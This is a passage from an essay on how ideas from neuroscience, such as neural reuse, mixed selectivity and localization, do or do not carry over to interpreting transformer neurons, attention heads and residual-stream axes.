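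Others want to import ways of reasoning as well. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies of networks stop once they have found a component that affects a behaviour. They recommend explaining a behaviour at four levels. Take factual recall:

- The capacity is to supply "Paris" when given "France" and "capital".
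- A possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, combines the scores and picks the highest.
- The basic operation might be a lookup, in which an input that matches a stored key retrieves the information attached to it.
- The parts that carry out the lookup might be layers of neurons.

A finding at one level limits what is plausible at the others. Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, which would probably expose a proposed mechanism if it were wrong. Researchers can check whether a method provides such a test by trying it on a network whose design they already know.

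In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Researchers would combine many techniques to break a behaviour into steps, assign the steps to parts, and put the system back together.

Hu and colleagues propose five principles, which the name-copying task can illustrate.

1. The choice of what to study is a hypothesis. Attention heads may or may not be the right parts for explaining how a model arrives at "Anna".
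2. Information in a network may go unused. Decoding "Anna" from a layer does not show that later layers read it there.
3. Causal relevance is different from causal role. Ablating a head may harm the answer even if the head does not copy names.
4. Knowing each part's role still leaves open how the parts depend on one another, such as whether a backup head works only when the main heads fail.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across training runs and models. If the heads change but the steps do not, the steps may be the better level of description.

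Hu and colleagues add that every one of these inferences depends on how the researcher took the measurements.

None of these proposals requires cortex and transformers to have the same organization. Vilas and colleagues even place the difference between the two fields at the level of implementation, meaning the components that carry out the computation. Reuse, degeneracy and polysemanticity all concern that level.

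### Regions and single neurons

Polysemanticity is a property of single units, so evidence that a cortical region has many uses does not predict polysemantic neurons. A cubic centimetre of grey matter contains about 50 million neurons, and even a small brain-imaging voxel holds nearly as many as the whole of Llama 3.1 8B. If half the neurons in a region served language and half served arithmetic, the region would serve both without any single neuron doing so. A region could also serve only vision while every neuron in it mixed colour and shape. For the same reason, a network full of single-purpose neurons would not be evidence against reuse in the brain.

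The obvious remedy is to compare neurons with neurons, and regions with large groups of components. Size seems to have a similar effect in brains and models, since Li and Subramani's large components belonged to more circuits, much as Anderson's large regions served more domains. But using one term at two scales can hide the difference between them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses "mixed selectivity" both for single neurons and for brain regions that support both word meaning and grammar. A region could fit the second use even if separate populations of neurons inside it handled meaning and grammar.

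An artificial neuron doesn't correspond exactly to a single cell either. An image network applies the same neuron at every position, so one set of weights takes the place of many cells with the same tuning. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, against about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. A transformer likewise applies each of its neurons at every token. It may therefore be fairer to compare one artificial neuron with a population of similar cells, though still not with a whole region.

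### Related uses and unrelated features

In Anderson's early theory, a circuit performs the same operation in each of its many uses, whereas the features of a polysemantic neuron are supposed to have nothing in common. Finding such a neuron therefore does not confirm the theory. A researcher who assumes that a single hidden operation must underlie all of the neuron's features may also end up with a description too vague to test.

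Shi, Li and colleagues note that in the standard analyses of mixed selectivity, every task variable has a value on every trial, so there is always some colour and some shape. Most features of text, by contrast, are absent most of the time, so unrelated features can share a neuron with little interference. The advantages of mixing task variables in the prefrontal cortex therefore give no reason to expect this kind of sharing.

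However, features may seem unrelated only because nobody has found the connection. For example, a V shape reportedly links cats and cars, and a word such as "bank" links two meanings. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, neurons that encode only the word were 6 percentage points worse at distinguishing its meanings than neurons that responded more strongly to one meaning. A small remainder of the shared neurons did appear to combine separate meanings, so this explanation accounts for some of the seemingly unrelated sharing, but not all of it.

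### An earlier function

In Anderson's theory, a reused circuit had a function before it acquired another. Pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, starts from random weights and adjusts all the components together. An attention head that serves two tasks at the end may never have served only one, so its role in both does not show that it was first used for one and later reused for the other.

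Anderson expected evolutionarily older brain regions to serve more tasks. The layers of a transformer are all equally old, which undermines any similar prediction based on age. Vilas and colleagues similarly caution that accounts of how organisms evolve and learn do not extend easily to artificial systems.

The roles of components do differ in age, though. Cammarata's neuron for "do it yourself" began as a detector of the letters "iy", so it was reused within pretraining. Researchers could use copies of a model saved during training to date each head's first clear role and test whether heads that acquired one early later joined more circuits. This would measure age more directly than Anderson's proxy, a region's distance from the back of the brain. But heads that specialize early may join more circuits only because their jobs are more common, so the test would have to compare heads whose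 first roles were about equally common.

### Axes that can be rotated

A biological neuron is a physical cell, but some of the units in a network depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ and the result by another matrix $W_2$. As *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains, one can apply any rotation $O$ to the middle step and undo it in the next:

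$$W_2W_1x = (W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x.$$

The output is the same for every input, but the intermediate activations have changed. If the first unit used to track cats and the second tracked cars, a 45° rotation makes both units depend on both cats and cars. Each unit now looks polysemantic, although each feature still has its own dimension, at right angles to the other.

Rotating a layer's values and later rotating them back can change what the network computes if a nonlinear function is applied in between. For example, ReLU turns the values $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate them by 45°, they become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

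The neurons in a transformer have an activation function, but the coordinates of the residual stream do not. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes privileged when something about the architecture makes them special, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. It would therefore be a mistake to count how many residual-stream coordinates respond to several features and compare the result with mixed-selectivity neurons in the prefrontal cortex. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), activation functions that favoured unusual directions made the activations cluster around those directions, which suggests that the nonlinearity largely determines which axes matter.

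In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are not completely arbitrary. de Varda and colleagues used part of a set of 627 sentences to match each unit in one language model to the most similar unit in another, then measured the correlation between matched units on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes. Across 12 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that favored the original axes in every comparison. The original axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than random axes did, though other axes matched both models and features much better.

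This preference for the original axes was near zero before training and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. The finding makes it reasonable to examine individual coordinates, but a coordinate that carries more information than a random direction can still respond to many things.

Vision is a better case for comparing units. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), image networks trained from different seeds matched better along their original axes than along rotated ones. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested for the same effect in brains as well as networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. According to de Varda and colleagues, later work by Khosla's group found that the original axes of sensory cortex and vision networks are much closer to the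 best possible alignment than those of language models. If so, conclusions about single-cell tuning in visual cortex may transfer better to image classifiers than to the residual stream of a language model.

### Distance, recurrence and noise

Long connections in a brain take more resources than short ones, so Anderson could treat the scattering of a function across the cortex as evidence of neural reuse. A transformer has no physical distance between its components, so this scattering has no direct counterpart there. The forum post *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* adds that a brain uses more energy when computations spread widely or run for a long time, which favors keeping them concentrated. An ordinary transformer does the same amount of arithmetic however its activity is distributed.

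Each transformer component also runs only once per token, so a neuron's activation for that token cannot change afterward. A face cell, by contrast, can switch codes about 100 milliseconds after an image appears.

Cortex and transformers also differ in how they store memories. Neurons that stay active to remember something may have to hold information from several moments at once. Shi, Li and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that had to reproduce their inputs after a delay. With $d$ features and a delay of $\tau$ steps, such a network must keep $d(\tau+1)$ values available, so three features and a delay of four steps require 15 values. In the solutions they analysed, a two-dimensional state could maintain five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, and only one with a delay of three steps or more. A transformer keeps separate results for each earlier token and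 looks them up through attention, so it has much less need to store different moments in the same dimensions.

Finally, a transformer run twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. So it doesn't need to spread information over many neurons to average out noise, unless dropout added noise during training.

These contrasts are not absolute. The order of a transformer's layers limits which components can influence which others, and a model generating a long answer takes its own earlier words as input, which is a form of recurrence. De Varda and colleagues also found similar results for Mamba, a model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. So at least one aspect of a language model's organization does not depend on how it handles time. Recurrent networks like those of Driscoll and colleagues are still a better choice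 than transformers for studying the timing of brain activity.

### Complete access

Questions about localization need not take as long to settle in networks as in brains, where neuroscientists have argued about them for two centuries. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know a network's architecture, training data and exact weights, and can run any experiment on it and observe all the consequences. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that they can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and that two laboratories can study the same neuron. Pooling slightly different brains creates false overlap in Anderson's data, but researchers who all have the same model don't need to pool.

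Researchers can rebuild part of a neural network to check their explanation of it, which nobody can do with a piece of cortex. After a team studied InceptionV1's curve circuit, which has more than 50,000 parameters, one member set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's account of how the original worked. The two circuits responded to images in very similar ways.

Researchers can have full access to a neural network and still not understand it. Vilas and colleagues recall that ambitious projects to map the brain's connections did not produce the hoped-for explanations of cognition, partly because circuits rarely match functions one to one. Hu and colleagues observe that research on image networks repeated much of the history of neuroscience despite its better tools. Researchers first found units that responded selectively to objects, and later learned that selectivity was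 a poor guide to how much a unit mattered. Outsiders also lack full access when a company keeps a model's weights private.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, suggests that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial networks, which can be recorded fully and without noise. Failure would be more informative than success, because a method that cannot find a known structure under these conditions is unlikely to find it in a brain, while one that succeeds may still fail when the recordings are noisy and cover few of the cells.

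### Methods and predictions

Most of the advice about method still applies despite these differences. Hu and colleagues' principles should apply to any system of interacting parts, and they are easier to follow in a transformer because researchers have complete access to it.

A few methods imported from neuroscience depend on how a system is organized. Representational similarity analysis, which was developed for brain recordings, measures how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli, then compares these differences across two systems. Rotating the axes leaves the usual versions of this measure unchanged, so a high score does not show that individual units match. A low score can also mislead. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an analysis in which two networks that store exactly the same features in superposition can look less alike than two that share only some of their features.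 *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) leaves open whether this applies to brain recordings, since nobody has established that sparse superposition describes brain activity well. It also notes that the tuning of some visual cells, including face cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species, which suggests that prominent features may get dedicated neurons.

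We should expect a prediction about organization to carry over from cortex to transformers only if both share the cause behind it. Transformers have no counterpart to evolutionary age or connection length, so predictions that rely on these lack a shared cause. Predictions based on the task itself have a better chance. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that do it well should tend to converge. Cao and Yamins (2021) call this the contravariance principle, and Kästner and Crook use it to argue that findings about one AI model may transfer to another.

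The principle gives weaker support for applying conclusions about brains to transformers. Both process language, but a brain also has to control a body, and a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read. In de Varda and colleagues' brain comparison, the best-matched single units in the language models had an average correlation of only about 0.07 with the responses of individual voxels to new sentences. Noise in the scans lowers that figure, and a voxel is not a neuron, so the low correlation does not rule out a deeper similarity. But even if a brain and a transformer converged on the same steps, they might divide those steps among their parts differently, as a single Pythia model did at different points in its training.
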